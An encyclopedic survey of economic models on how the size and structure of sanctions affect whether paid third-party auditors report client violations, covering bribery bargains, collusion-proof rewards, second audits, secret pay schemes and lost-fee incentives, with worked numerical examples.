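# Incentives for third-party auditors to report violations under different sanction regimes

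## How paid audits feed penalties

A third-party audit is an examination of an organisation by a body that is neither part of it nor one of its customers. Governments rely on such audits to enforce rules on food, factories and company accounts, among other things. The audited business typically chooses and pays the auditor, and the regulator acts on the auditor's report. A bad report can lead to a fine, the loss of a licence or a lawsuit. The penalty for a violation therefore also affects what the auditor stands to gain or lose by reporting it. Depending on the arrangement, a harsher penalty can lead auditors to report more or fewer violations to the regulator.

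Third-party assessment of regulatory compliance is common in the United States. ACUS's *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from the body that advises federal agencies on procedure, covers private assessment of imported food, children's products, medical devices, mobile phones and workplace electrical equipment. Agencies usually adopt these programmes because their budgets do not keep pace with the growing number of businesses they oversee. McAllister's *Harnessing Private Regulation* (2014) examined eight such programmes at six agencies. In six of the eight, a business that wants to show compliance must contract with a private assessor. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from a Washington group that works on technology and civil rights, surveys similar schemes that legislators, officials and companies have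 recently proposed for artificial intelligence.

### The parts of the system

The *client* is the firm under audit, the *auditor* is the outside body that examines it, and the *authority* is any regulator, prosecutor or court that can act on the auditor's findings. Ordinarily, the client signs a contract and opens its site or records, and the auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the rule and issues a report. The authority then decides whether to impose a penalty. According to ACUS, agencies generally cannot or do not hand their legal powers to private assessors. The assessors carry out technical tasks, and the agency relies on the results in its own enforcement.

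The auditor controls much of what the authority knows, though it imposes no penalties itself. The *client sanction* is what the client loses if the auditor's report reveals a violation, such as a fine, a suspension, the loss of a licence or damages in court. The *auditor sanction* is what the auditor loses if caught concealing or missing a violation. The *reporting rate* is the share of violations known to the auditor that it reports. An auditor may withhold a violation for many reasons. The crudest is *collusion*, an open or tacit agreement to withhold or soften a finding in return for something of value, which economists often model as a bribe.

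### Audits, inspections and whistleblowing

ANSI, the American standards institute, follows the international standard ISO 19011 in defining an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining audit evidence and evaluating ...". Under this scheme, an internal or first-party audit is one that an organisation conducts on itself, even if it brings in outside consultants to act on its behalf. Customers, or people working for them, carry out second-party audits, and independent bodies carry out third-party audits.

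With an internal audit, the firm learns of the violation first and decides what to do about it. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that has studied AI accountability, observed that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It also warned that requiring disclosure of internal reviews can make them less candid. Some regimes address this by reducing sanctions for firms that find their own violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them. The reduction gives firms a reason to disclose, but no outside auditor's fee depends on it.

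A government inspection differs from a paid audit in who employs the examiner, although ISO notes reproduced by ERA, the European Union's rail agency, count government agencies among third-party auditors. A commercial auditor may lose a customer by writing a damning report, but an inspector on a public salary does not. Inspectors can be corrupt too, and *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes the corruption of enforcers among the complications of its theory. But an inspector's temptation has to come from outside the job, whereas a paid auditor's arises from the contract itself.

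In whistleblowing, an employee decides whether to report, and that employee knows the firm from inside and may have taken part in the violation. Angelucci and Han modelled employees who come forward with incriminating evidence, and distinguished sanctions on the company from sanctions on the individual. A sanction on the company affects the employer's decisions directly, while one on the individual changes what the employee will do and affects the employer only through the wages it must pay. They found it best to grant partial amnesty to an employer whose employees report its misconduct, because the employer then has reason to encourage reports. An auditor usually did not commit the violation and so needs no amnesty for it, but its fee, reputation and own liability are at stake.

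### What varies between sanction regimes

Sanction regimes differ most visibly in the size of the client's penalty, but the penalty's structure also matters. *Graduated sanctions* increase in steps as violations become more serious or are repeated. An *all-or-nothing sanction* is a single drastic consequence, such as closure, for any finding above a set threshold. An auditor who reports a modest breach exposes the client to a modest loss under graduated sanctions, but under an all-or-nothing rule the same report may end the client's business and, with it, the auditor's contract.

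A sanction may also either follow automatically from a finding or depend on the authority's discretion. Discretion lets the authority soften a harsh rule and gives the auditor some reason to think that a report will not automatically lead to disaster. It also makes the effective sanction smaller than the one in the statute. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, for example, Parliament had legislated the death penalty for many lesser offences, but the courts seldom carried it out.

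ACUS treats removing auditors from the programme as a key measure, either temporarily by suspending their accreditation or permanently by withdrawing it. The law can go further by imposing *gatekeeper liability*, which holds outside professionals responsible for a client's wrongdoing that they failed to stop or disclose. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor who had signed the accounts in 93 of 533 cases (17%) of misrepresented financial statements. They note that auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case, so the figure cannot show whether enforcement is too weak. It does show that the penalty an auditor should expect differs from the penalty set in law.

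In a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) compared two ways of hiring and paying auditors. One group of plants chose and paid their auditors directly, as was usual. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and ran random *backchecks*, which are independent second measurements that test an auditor's report. Other designs would have insurers pay, or fund audits from a levy on the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses both for AI developers but notes that there is little evidence on how well such alternatives work. Payment is not the only influence on auditors. *The Integrity of Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, by Short and Toffel, reviews studies of financial, regulatory and supply-chain auditors and concludes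 that monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the firm, when they can sell it other services and when they face more competition.

The last variable is whether the audit report goes first to the client or to the authority. If the client receives it first, it can dispute the draft, replace the auditor or commission a second opinion before the authority sees anything. ACUS suggests that in some circumstances an agency may require assessors to send their results to it directly. Clients can have legitimate reasons to dispute a draft, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors. The difficulty is allowing that without letting the company bargain over the conclusions.

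### Three ways a violation escapes

An authority may not learn of a violation because the auditor does not look for it. The auditor might skip the night shift, sample the clean outlet or accept the client's own figures. An auditor who suspects that a finding would be awkward can choose a narrow scope and later say truthfully that it found nothing.

The auditor may instead find the violation and conceal it by leaving it out of the report. A penalty for false reporting applies most clearly to this failure, because the auditor knew about the violation. Concealment may still be hard to prove, because only the auditor and the client know what the auditor saw.

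An auditor may also report a violation in softened words, calling a serious breach an area for improvement or a failed test inconclusive. The authority then receives a report that will trigger a smaller sanction or none. Brundage and colleagues describe similar pressures on the outside assessors of AI companies. These assessors depend on cooperative relations for access to future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardise that access. Bad publicity after a critical disclosure gives them another reason to soften their conclusions.

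Backchecks catch auditors who did not measure or who changed the number, but they do little about how auditors word their findings. Liability for false assurance may even encourage narrower audits, since auditors who bear it tend to favour yes-or-no questions, as NTIA noted, and these leave little room for judgement about whether the client is safe.

### Becker's argument for high fines

Modern economic thinking about penalties starts with the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the money value of the punishment, p the probability of conviction and U the person's utility, the expected utility of offending is

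p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y minus p × f. Only the product of the probability and the fine matters, so a 50% chance of a $10,000 fine deters as much as a 1% chance of a $500,000 fine.

Raising the fine costs society less than raising the probability of punishment. Becker added up the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. A fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money, while police, inspectors and courts use up real resources. If the state halves the probability and doubles the fine, the number of offences stays the same and enforcement costs fall. Becker concluded that, for risk-neutral offenders, the state should push the probability towards zero and raise the fine to match.

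Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if the probability of detection is fixed, the best fine equals the harm divided by that probability. For example, a violation that does $100,000 of damage and is detected one time in four calls for a $400,000 fine. If the state can also choose the probability, the best fine for a risk-neutral offender is the largest one the offender can pay, combined with a low probability of detection. This second result is weaker when offenders are risk-averse, because the risk of a large, rare fine is then harmful in itself.

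It seems obvious that a regulator that relies on paid audits should audit fewer firms, audit them less thoroughly, and impose very heavy fines on those that fail.

The argument assumes that raising the fine does not change the probability of punishment. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this assumption in a note, but add that when sanctions are high, juries may convict less readily and offenders may work harder to escape detection. Becker had already recognised the jury problem and allowed that it could make moderate punishments best. A central result of Andreoni's *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) is that where courts convict only beyond reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so uniform maximum penalties may encourage the offences they were meant to prevent.

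A paid auditor makes the assumption harder to defend. The auditor can prevent a penalty by leaving a finding out of the report, much as a juror can by declining to convict, but the auditor may also be taking money from the party accused of the violation.

### The expected penalty and the backfire test

The pieces fit into one expression. For a client that commits a violation,

expected penalty = chance of discovery × reporting rate × client sanction.

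The chance of discovery is the probability that the auditor finds the violation. It falls if the auditor does not look for violations, and the reporting rate falls if the auditor conceals what they find. Softened wording in a report reduces the sanction that follows, so the sanction term should be the loss a client can expect after a report. Under a discretionary regime, that loss may be well below the legal maximum.

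Suppose auditors discover every violation and report 60% of them when the fine is $1 million. The expected penalty is $0.6 million per violation. If the legislature triples the fine to $3 million, clients have far more to lose, and auditors might report only 15% of violations. The expected penalty would then fall by a quarter, to $0.45 million.

A harsher sanction lowers the expected penalty when the reporting rate falls by a larger factor than the sanction rises. Here the sanction tripled and the reporting rate fell by a factor of four. With the $3 million sanction, a reporting rate of 20% would have kept the expected penalty unchanged. For small changes, the expected penalty falls whenever a 1% increase in the sanction cuts the reporting rate by more than 1%.

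Between the two fines lies a better one. If the reporting rate declines in a straight line from 60% to 15% as the fine goes from $1 million to $3 million, the results are these:

| Client sanction | Reporting rate | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 million | 60.0% | $0.60 million |
| $1.5 million | 48.8% | $0.73 million |
| $2.0 million | 37.5% | $0.75 million |
| $2.5 million | 26.3% | $0.66 million |
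| $3.0 million | 15.0% | $0.45 million |

The peak comes at a fine of about $1.83 million. The straight-line fall in the reporting rate is a simplifying assumption. Real auditors might not react until the fine threatens the client's survival, or might stop reporting abruptly at that point. Evidence is needed to show whether the reporting rate falls in practice, and how steeply.

A higher fine can also change how many violations auditors find. Suppose the tripled fine leaves the reporting rate at 25%. If auditors find every violation, the expected penalty is 25% of $3 million, or $0.75 million, which passes the test. But if clients respond by hiding violations better, so that auditors find only 70% of them, the expected penalty is $0.525 million and the reform fails. When the discovery rate changes, the test has to use the discovery rate multiplied by the reporting rate.

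Changes in the expected penalty can be a misleading guide to deterrence, depending on the client's attitude to risk. A client that dislikes risk may fear a small chance of ruin more than the average loss suggests, so a harsher sanction could still deter it when the expected penalty has fallen slightly. Becker thought offenders often preferred risk, because studies of American felonies usually found that the chance of conviction had more effect than the punishment. A harsher sanction would deter such a client less, even where the expected penalty has risen slightly.

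The expected penalty measures only deterrence, but a regulator also wants to learn about violations so that they can be fixed. In the table, raising the fine from $1 million to $2 million increases the expected penalty by a quarter but cuts the share of violations the authority hears about from 60% to 37.5%. If a violation is a cracked dam or a contaminated batch of medicine, that loss of information may matter more than the gain in deterrence.

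## Models in which the client can buy the auditor's silence

Whether a harsher sanction backfires depends on how steeply the reporting rate falls as sanctions rise. One family of economic models derives that fall from the money at stake. In these models, the auditor has evidence of a violation, and the client offers to pay the auditor to suppress it. A client facing a larger sanction will pay more, so harsher sanctions make larger bribes possible. A promise of repeat business can serve the same purpose legally, but the basic models treat the payment as cash.

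### The bargain

Let S be the sanction on the client. Suppose the authority later uncovers a concealed violation with probability d, perhaps through a backcheck, a tip or an accident. If it does, the auditor loses P, and the client pays S plus a surcharge T for the cover-up.

If the auditor reports the violation, the client loses S and the auditor loses nothing. If the client pays a bribe B for silence, it has spent B and still runs a risk d of losing S + T. The client prefers the bribe if

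B + d(S + T) < S,

which means that it will pay anything up to (1 − d)S − dT. The auditor pockets B and runs a risk d of losing P, so it wants more than dP. A bribe that suits both exists whenever the client's maximum is above the auditor's minimum:

(1 − d)S > d(P + T).

The left side is the sanction the pair can expect to avoid, and the right side is the extra punishment they can expect to suffer. The bribe drops out because it only moves money from the client to the auditor.

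Take a client sanction of $1 million, a 10% chance of exposure, an auditor sanction of $2 million and a surcharge of $1 million. The client will pay up to $800,000 and the auditor will accept anything above $200,000, so a deal leaves them $600,000 better off between them. To rule out every deal, the authority must set P + T to at least S(1 − d)/d. The multiple depends heavily on the chance of exposure:

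| Chance of exposure (d) | Penalties for concealment needed (P + T) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × S |
| 25% | 3 × S |
| 10% | 9 × S |
| 5% | 19 × S |
| 1% | 99 × S |

If the chance of exposure is 10%, deterring the client from buying the auditor's silence takes $9 million in penalties for concealment on top of a $1 million fine, or $27 million on top of a $3 million fine. Tripling the fine and changing nothing else therefore makes silence more attractive. Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 25% cuts the penalties needed by two-thirds.

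Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, derived the same condition for police officers and inspectors. They assumed that the state reverses the bribe when it discovers one, which changes the size of the bribe but not the condition.

### When the auditor's assets are too small

Penalties of nine times the fine may be more than the auditor and client can pay. Suppose the auditor has assets of $2 million and the client is worth $5 million. After a $1 million fine, the client has only $4 million left to pay a surcharge, so P + T can be at most $6 million. This is less than the $9 million required, so the client will buy the auditor's silence.

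If exposure costs both parties everything they have, the auditor reports only when the client sanction is no larger than d times their combined wealth, which here is 10% of $7 million, or $700,000. At any heavier sanction, there is a bribe that both would accept.

An all-or-nothing sanction makes this worse. Closure takes the client's whole $5 million, leaving nothing for a surcharge, so a client caught paying for silence is no worse off than one whose auditor reported it. To deter the bribe, the auditor alone would have to stand to lose $45 million. Graduated sanctions leave the client with more to lose if it is caught bribing. Prison could also make up the shortfall in penalties, since it does not depend on assets, if the law allows it and prosecutors can prove the concealment.

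### What bribes do to deterrence

A client that buys an auditor's silence pays a bribe, which the expected-penalty formula leaves out. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that an enforcement officer and an offender split the gain from a deal according to their bargaining power. If the officer takes half the gain and the state makes no attempt to detect or punish bribes, an offender who would have paid a $10,000 fine pays a $5,000 bribe instead, and deterrence falls by half.

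The same rule applied to the client worth $5 million and the auditor worth $2 million gives these results, with a 10% chance of exposure:

| Client sanction | Does the auditor report? | Client's expected loss if they split the gain evenly | Client's expected loss if the client keeps the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Yes | $0.50 million | $0.50 million |
| $0.7 million | Yes | $0.70 million | $0.70 million |
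| $1.0 million | No | $0.85 million | $0.70 million |
| $2.0 million | No | $1.35 million | $0.70 million |
| $5.0 million | No | $2.85 million | $0.70 million |

Above $700,000, the authority learns nothing from the auditor. The violation still becomes more expensive for the client as the sanction rises, provided the auditor can demand a share of what its silence saves the client. If the client holds all the bargaining power, as a firm that can easily hire another auditor might, a harsher sanction adds no deterrence. Deterrence does not fall in either case, so this simple model strongly supports the claim that harsh sanctions suppress reports but gives much less support to the claim that they encourage violations.

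Polinsky and Shavell found that even with bribery, the best fine is the largest one the offender can pay. In their example, the bribe is half the fine, so a legislature could undo the effect of bribery on a $100 fine by doubling it, which raises the bribe from $50 to $100. This works only if the fine started below the maximum, as it might where offenders dislike risk.

Garoupa and Jellal (2002), in *Information, Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, reached a different conclusion by assuming that enforcers differ in their private cost of corruption, such as guilt or lost prospects, and that the offender cannot see this cost. The offender therefore offers a single bribe, which enforcers with low private costs accept and the rest refuse. A larger fine makes a larger offer worthwhile, so more enforcers accept.

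This makes reporting fall gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. Suppose the private costs of exposure are spread evenly between zero and $1 million, the chance of exposure is 10% and P + T is $3 million. By Garoupa and Jellal's formula, every auditor reports at a client sanction of $333,000. The reporting rate is 70% at $400,000, 25% at $500,000 and zero at about $556,000, so raising the sanction by two-thirds from $333,000 eliminates reporting.

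Garoupa and Jellal concluded that the maximum fine is not always best, because the government must spend more on catching corruption as the fine rises. The government may do better to lower the fine for the offence, spend less on detection and raise the surcharge on offenders who bribe. They found that the fine should stay at its maximum where the original offence is harder to detect than the bribe.

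### The cost of keeping an auditor honest

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) began the study of bribes in organisations with three tiers: an owner, a supervisor, and an agent who does the work. The supervisor either finds hard evidence about the agent or finds nothing conclusive, and can hide evidence but cannot forge it. When the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent will pay to have it hidden. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for producing the evidence, but the reward has to match what the agent would pay. The possibility of collusion thus costs the owner money even if the agent never pays a bribe.

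*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) applies this reasoning to company audits. Shareholders use an auditor's report to set the terms for a manager who knows more about the firm than they do. The audit is imperfect, and the manager and auditor can collude. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer, and therefore the cost of preventing collusion. With no other check, keeping the auditor honest takes a reward of about $1 million if the manager would lose $1 million from a bad report, and about $5 million if the manager would lose $5 million.

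Kofman and Lawarrée found that maximum deterrence was undesirable even with unlimited punishments, risk-neutral people and free audits, whereas Becker's argument would imply the heaviest possible punishment here. They did not find that light punishment works better. Auditors were useful only if they had good information and the manager's liability was high.

They also distinguished internal auditors, who cost nothing but can collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but cannot collude. The best contract may include random external audits. These raise d in the bargaining condition and so reduce what the manager will pay the internal auditor.

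A follow-up paper, *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), drops the assumption that every auditor will take a bribe. In this model, the owner does not know whether the auditor is honest. A reward large enough to stop dishonest auditors from taking bribes also goes to honest ones, who would have refused anyway. Tolerating collusion saves that money but weakens the punishment, because dishonest auditors let managers escape it. Once the punishment is high enough, tolerating collusion is always better.

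Suppose 60% of auditors are honest, auditors always find cheating, and a manager can gain $1 million by cheating. With a $2 million punishment, the honest auditors alone impose an expected loss of $1.2 million, which is enough to deter cheating even if the other 40% sell their silence for almost nothing. Raising the punishment to $10 million increases that expected loss to $6 million, but the reward needed to get the dishonest auditors to report also rises towards $10 million. Harsher punishment therefore makes their reports less valuable for deterrence and more expensive to obtain. This result depends on there being enough honest auditors, and it is of little use to an authority that needs to learn about violations in order to fix them.

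### Auditors who stop looking

In the models so far, the auditor has already found the violation. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) studies an inspector who must first make an effort to monitor a factory's pollution, and finds that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution.

A stiffer penalty for corruption can increase pollution, because the prospect of a bribe gives a corrupt inspector a motive to look for violations. Suppose the inspector checks carefully 60% of the time and takes a $100,000 bribe from a factory caught polluting. The factory's expected cost of polluting is $60,000. If a stiffer penalty makes bribes less profitable for the inspector, careful checks might fall to 30%. Even if the bribe rises to $150,000 to cover the inspector's greater risk, the factory's expected cost falls to $45,000, and it pollutes more.

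Mookherjee and Png considered bribery an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and argued that society should eliminate it. A penalty increase too small to end bribery is risky because it weakens the inspector's corrupt reason to look for violations without providing an honest one. A fixed audit fee does not reward the auditor for finding violations either, so a heavier penalty for concealing them may lead auditors to find fewer.

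The client can also pay the auditor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover payments to a supervisor who agrees to stop monitoring. They found that the owner can ignore such deals when monitoring is likely to yield information with little effort, but that the deals matter more when monitoring is laborious. They are also harder to punish, because an auditor who never looked has no evidence to hide. The authority therefore has to check whether the auditor did the work as well as whether the report is true.

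### Rewards, and the threat to innocent clients

Adding a reward R for reporting changes the bargaining condition, because the auditor gives up R by staying silent. A deal is impossible if

R ≥ S − d(S + T + P).

With the earlier figures of a $1 million client sanction, a $1 million surcharge, a $2 million auditor sanction and a 10% chance of exposure, the reward must be at least $600,000. Increasing the client sanction to $2 million raises the minimum reward to $1.5 million.

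The auditor's reward could come from the fine. Garoupa and Jellal recall that Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 that private enforcers keep the fines offenders pay, which would leave them no reason to take bribes. This does not work when the sanction is closure or suspension, because the authority then collects no fine. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that enforcers may also put too much effort into chasing rewards and neglect tasks that earn none, and that they will want higher average pay to make up for an uncertain income.

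The most serious drawback is extortion. An auditor who can earn a reward for reporting violations can threaten to report an innocent client unless the client pays. The threat is credible only if the auditor would gain by carrying it out. Suppose the authority detects 10% of false accusations and, when it does, cancels the reward and takes the auditor's $2 million. A false report is then profitable whenever the reward exceeds about $222,000. The $600,000 reward needed to prevent bribery is well above that, so no single reward can prevent both bribery and extortion in this example. At that reward, if the two sides evenly split the gain from avoiding a false report, an innocent client will pay $620,000.

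Harsher sanctions on clients increase both the bribe an auditor can demand from a violator and the amount an auditor can extort from an innocent firm. Extortion weakens deterrence because it makes obeying the rule more expensive. If violators face an expected loss of $1,000 and innocent firms face $200 because of extortion, breaking the rule costs only $800 more than obeying it. Polinsky and Shavell calculated the effects of bribery and extortion for offenders with $10,000 to lose, an 11% chance of detection and officers who capture 70% of the gain from a deal. Without corruption, the law deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence. Bribery lowers that threshold to $770, and extortion lowers it further to $539.

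They concluded that the best reward is either low enough to make false accusations unprofitable or high enough to eliminate bribes. In a version of the example where the state also punishes corruption, preventing bribes would have taken an $8,000 reward, but the best reward was only $638, and the state tolerated the remaining bribery. When officers were weaker and had fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rose to $9,600, and the state tolerated extortion.

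Polinsky and Shavell argued that the state should not punish extortion itself, because an officer who can no longer take money from an innocent person will report that person instead, which is worse for the victim. They acknowledged that this may not hold if officers have to work to create opportunities for framing, or if innocent people overestimate an officer's willingness to carry out the threat.

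Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006), in *Allowing the lesser of two evils*, traced the problem to whether the evidence is what they call hard or soft. A police officer needs hard evidence, such as a blood test, to convict a drunk driver, so a reward for convictions does not endanger sober drivers. Soft evidence, such as the officer's word, may be enough to convict someone of running a red light, so a reward there invites false accusations.

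In the model of Khalil and colleagues, a supervisor can hide evidence alone but can forge proof of good work only with the agent's help. To prevent forgery, the owner has to reward the supervisor for admitting that the evidence is inconclusive. The supervisor can then threaten to hide genuine proof of good work and collect that reward. They found that the owner may do best to allow some bribery but should never allow extortion, because a bribe partially penalises an agent who has done wrong, whereas extortion penalises good behaviour. They advised making the evidence harder to forge.

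A client that chooses its auditor has some protection against threats because it can avoid firms known for making them. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, makes bribery harder but removes that protection, so it needs backchecks that can clear a client as well as confirm a violation.

### Sending a second auditor

A second auditor can replace most of the enormous penalties in the basic bargain. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) assumed that any auditor can be corrupted and that the owner sends two at once. Both auditors see the truth, and if their reports differ, the truthful one gets a reward and the other a punishment.

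An agent with $1 million at stake cannot profitably pay more than that in total, so it can offer each auditor at most $500,000 if both must stay silent. A reward just above $500,000 gives an auditor a reason to tell the truth when the other stays silent. A punishment of the same size for staying silent gives an auditor a reason to do so when the other is honest, so both tell the truth. In the basic bargain, the same stake required penalties of $9 million when the chance of exposure was 10%.

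This approach requires a second audit every time and auditors who cannot coordinate. Kofman and Lawarrée noted that collusion is more likely if the same people play the game repeatedly. This is a serious limitation in a market with only a handful of specialist auditors.

An owner who saves money by sending the second auditor only occasionally may not be able to prevent bribery by punishing liars more severely. Kofman and Lawarrée showed that even an infinite punishment can fail. If every auditor expects the others to take bribes, none expects a lie to be exposed, so the size of the punishment doesn't matter. Suppose the owner sends a second auditor 20% of the time, pays a $1 million reward for exposing a lie and does not tell auditors whether they are first or second. An auditor will stay silent for a bribe of about $167,000, and the agent can afford to pay about $833,000.

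Their solution was to sometimes tell the second auditor that it is second. An auditor who knows this also knows that the first one lied, and can collect the reward by reporting the lie. The agent cannot afford to outbid the reward, so the first auditor faces a real risk of exposure. If the owner informs half of the second auditors, the first auditor has a 10% chance of being followed by an informed one. By their formulas, a $950,000 reward then prevents collusion if the punishment exceeds about $8.05 million. The reward and punishment together total $9 million, the same multiple as in the basic bargain. Occasional second audits save on audit fees, but they again require very large penalties.

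### Keeping the auditor's pay secret

A client who does not know what the auditor stands to lose cannot be sure how large a bribe to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) proposes exploiting this uncertainty by varying monitors' incentives and keeping each monitor's terms private. A monitor who lies loses its pay if the authority finds out.

Suppose a violation is worth $100,000 to the client, prosecution would cost it $200,000, and the authority detects a false report 10% of the time. If the client knows the auditor's pay, the authority has to put $1 million of that pay at risk to deter the violation. The auditor's expected loss from a false report is then $100,000, so a bribe large enough to cover it uses up the client's entire gain from the violation.

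If half the auditors have $1 million of pay at risk and the other half have none, and the client does not know which is which, an offer of $100,000 buys any auditor's silence but leaves the client no profit. A token offer buys only the silence of auditors with nothing at risk, so the client faces an even chance of losing $200,000, which also cancels the gain. The violation is no longer profitable, and the average pay at risk has fallen to $500,000. By Ortner and Chassang's formula, the best distribution of pay lowers that average to about $307,000.

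In this scheme, a harsher client sanction reduces the average pay that must be at risk to prevent collusion. If prosecution would cost the client $1 million, only one auditor in ten needs to have high pay at risk, and the average falls to $100,000 before any finer adjustment. Fear of meeting a well-paid auditor deters the client from offering a bribe, and that fear grows with the sanction. Kofman and Lawarrée's conclusion that punishment raises the cost of preventing collusion therefore depends partly on the client knowing what the auditor has to lose.

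Ortner and Chassang point to a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could no longer assume that an inspector would take a bribe.

Varying auditors' pay does not always help. Auditors already differ in their private reluctance to take bribes, so the client is uncertain what bribe an auditor will accept. Depending on how that reluctance is distributed, varying pay can make the low-paid auditors so cheap to bribe that the client benefits overall. The scheme also requires that the authority stick to its announced mixture of pay and that auditors have no way of proving their terms to a client. The last condition would be hard to meet where the client signs the auditor's contract.

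Ortner and Chassang showed that an authority that does not know how reluctant its auditors are to report can learn more from comparing reports by auditors on different pay within the same scheme than from total reports. Total reports can rise either because violations rise or because auditors become more honest. A small shift towards the pay levels at which auditors report more reduces violations, provided that auditors respond only to their own incentives and the change does not make violations more profitable.

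Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, designed a secret lottery that gives the client and the auditor private information. In their example, a developer expects a £10 million profit from a hotel, and an auditor may find evidence that it would harm wildlife. A reward of £10.1 million for producing the evidence would defeat any bribe but would be expensive. The regulator instead sends the developer and the auditor each a secret random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor produces evidence, the regulator reveals both numbers and pays £10.1 million to whoever has the higher number, but only if that number is at least twice the other.

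Half the time nobody wins, so the average cost is £5.05 million. Someone with a very high number prefers to refuse a bribe and wait for the draw. The other side can work this out and infer that anyone still willing to bargain has a lower number. People with the highest remaining numbers then refuse too, and so on until nobody will make a deal. This is called a lemons problem, after the used-car market, where buyers suspect that any car on offer is a bad one, or "lemon".

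An outside fixer who collected both numbers could defeat this simple version. Stapenhurst and Clausen therefore made the required margin random as well, and proved that this blocks every form of negotiation at the lowest possible cost. Adding more auditors lowers the cost further. However, the developer can win the prize even after the auditor has exposed its violation. Their version for compliance cases gives the auditor better odds, to avoid rewarding the violator more than necessary. The authority also has to make both parties look at their numbers and keep their prizes, and stop them from proving their numbers to each other.

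### Enforceable deals, hard evidence and risk

Most of these models assume that both sides keep a corrupt deal. A court will not enforce one, so an auditor could take the money and ask for more, and a client who expected this would not pay. Polinsky and Shavell thought the parties could usually solve this problem. The auditor can give the client the evidence, agree not to collect it, or keep its deals so that clients will offer it more bribes later.

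Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, argued that if auditors and managers could enforce any secret deal, shareholders would do best to make the auditor's fee depend on its report, and lawsuits would have only a limited role. In practice, auditors' fees do not depend on their conclusions, and auditors face lawsuits when they fail. Acemoglu explained this with a model in which no side deal is enforceable and the auditor stays silent to keep future work. Models with enforceable bribes therefore fit a corrupt inspection better than an ordinary audit contract.

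A client can also use threats to silence an auditor. Chassang and Padró i Miquel modelled a wrongdoer who retaliates against likely informants. If the authority acts only when the monitor reports a problem, its action reveals who reported it. The authority can protect the monitor by making its response depend less closely on the report, for example by sometimes investigating clients who received clean reports. If a sanction follows automatically from a finding, the monitor lacks this protection.

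The evidence in most of these models is also clearer than in a real audit. Tirole's supervisor cannot forge evidence, and Kofman and Lawarrée's two auditors both see the truth perfectly. If a finding depends on judgement, two honest auditors may disagree, and a rule that punishes whichever one looks wrong will punish mistakes too. Auditors may then report whatever conclusion they expect the other to reach. An auditor who has taken a bribe can also defend a lenient conclusion as an honest opinion. That lowers d, and the table of required penalties shows how much larger the penalty must be when d is low.

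Finally, the basic condition assumes that both parties care only about average gains and losses. A bribe replaces a certain loss with a smaller payment and a small chance of a much larger loss. At a 10% chance of exposure, penalties below nine times the sanction can therefore deter people who dislike risk, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that such people are easier to deter from corruption. Risk aversion also weakens remedies based on lotteries. Stapenhurst and Clausen point out that a certain bribe then looks better than an uncertain prize, and the authority may have to raise the prizes to compensate. A client close to bankruptcy may be harder to deter, since it has little left to lose if the authority discovers the deal.

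## Models without bribes: lost business, doubtful evidence and hidden violations

An auditor who would never take a bribe may still fail to report a violation. The client could move its business to a more agreeable firm, the evidence may be doubtful, or the client may have hidden the violation well because it fears the penalty. In economic models of these situations, a harsher sanction often reduces reporting, as it does in models with bribes, but for different reasons. In some cases it increases reporting.

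### The fees an auditor stands to lose

Reporting a violation puts the auditor's future fees from that client at risk. Staying silent risks punishment and a damaged reputation if the truth comes out. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, and q the amount by which a report raises the chance of dismissal. As before, d is the chance that the authority later uncovers the concealed violation. L is what the auditor then loses, counting both the auditor sanction and the harm to its reputation. The auditor reports the violation if

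q × V < d × L.

The client sanction affects this comparison through q, because a client that has just paid a ruinous fine on the auditor's word is more likely to look for another auditor than one that has paid a small fine. Take an auditor that expects $300,000 of profit from a client over five years, faces a 10% chance of exposure and would lose $2 million if exposed. With some invented figures for the risk of dismissal, the comparison looks like this:

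| Client sanction | Rise in chance of dismissal | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the auditor report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 20% | $60,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| $1 million | 60% | $180,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| $3 million | 90% | $270,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Closure | 100% | $300,000 | $200,000 | No |

Raising the fine from $1 million to $3 million stops this auditor from reporting, even without a bribe. But the auditor can lose at most the $300,000 the client is worth to it, so it will report at any client sanction once L exceeds $3 million. When the client could pay a bribe, a $3 million fine required $27 million in penalties for concealment, and a larger fine required more.

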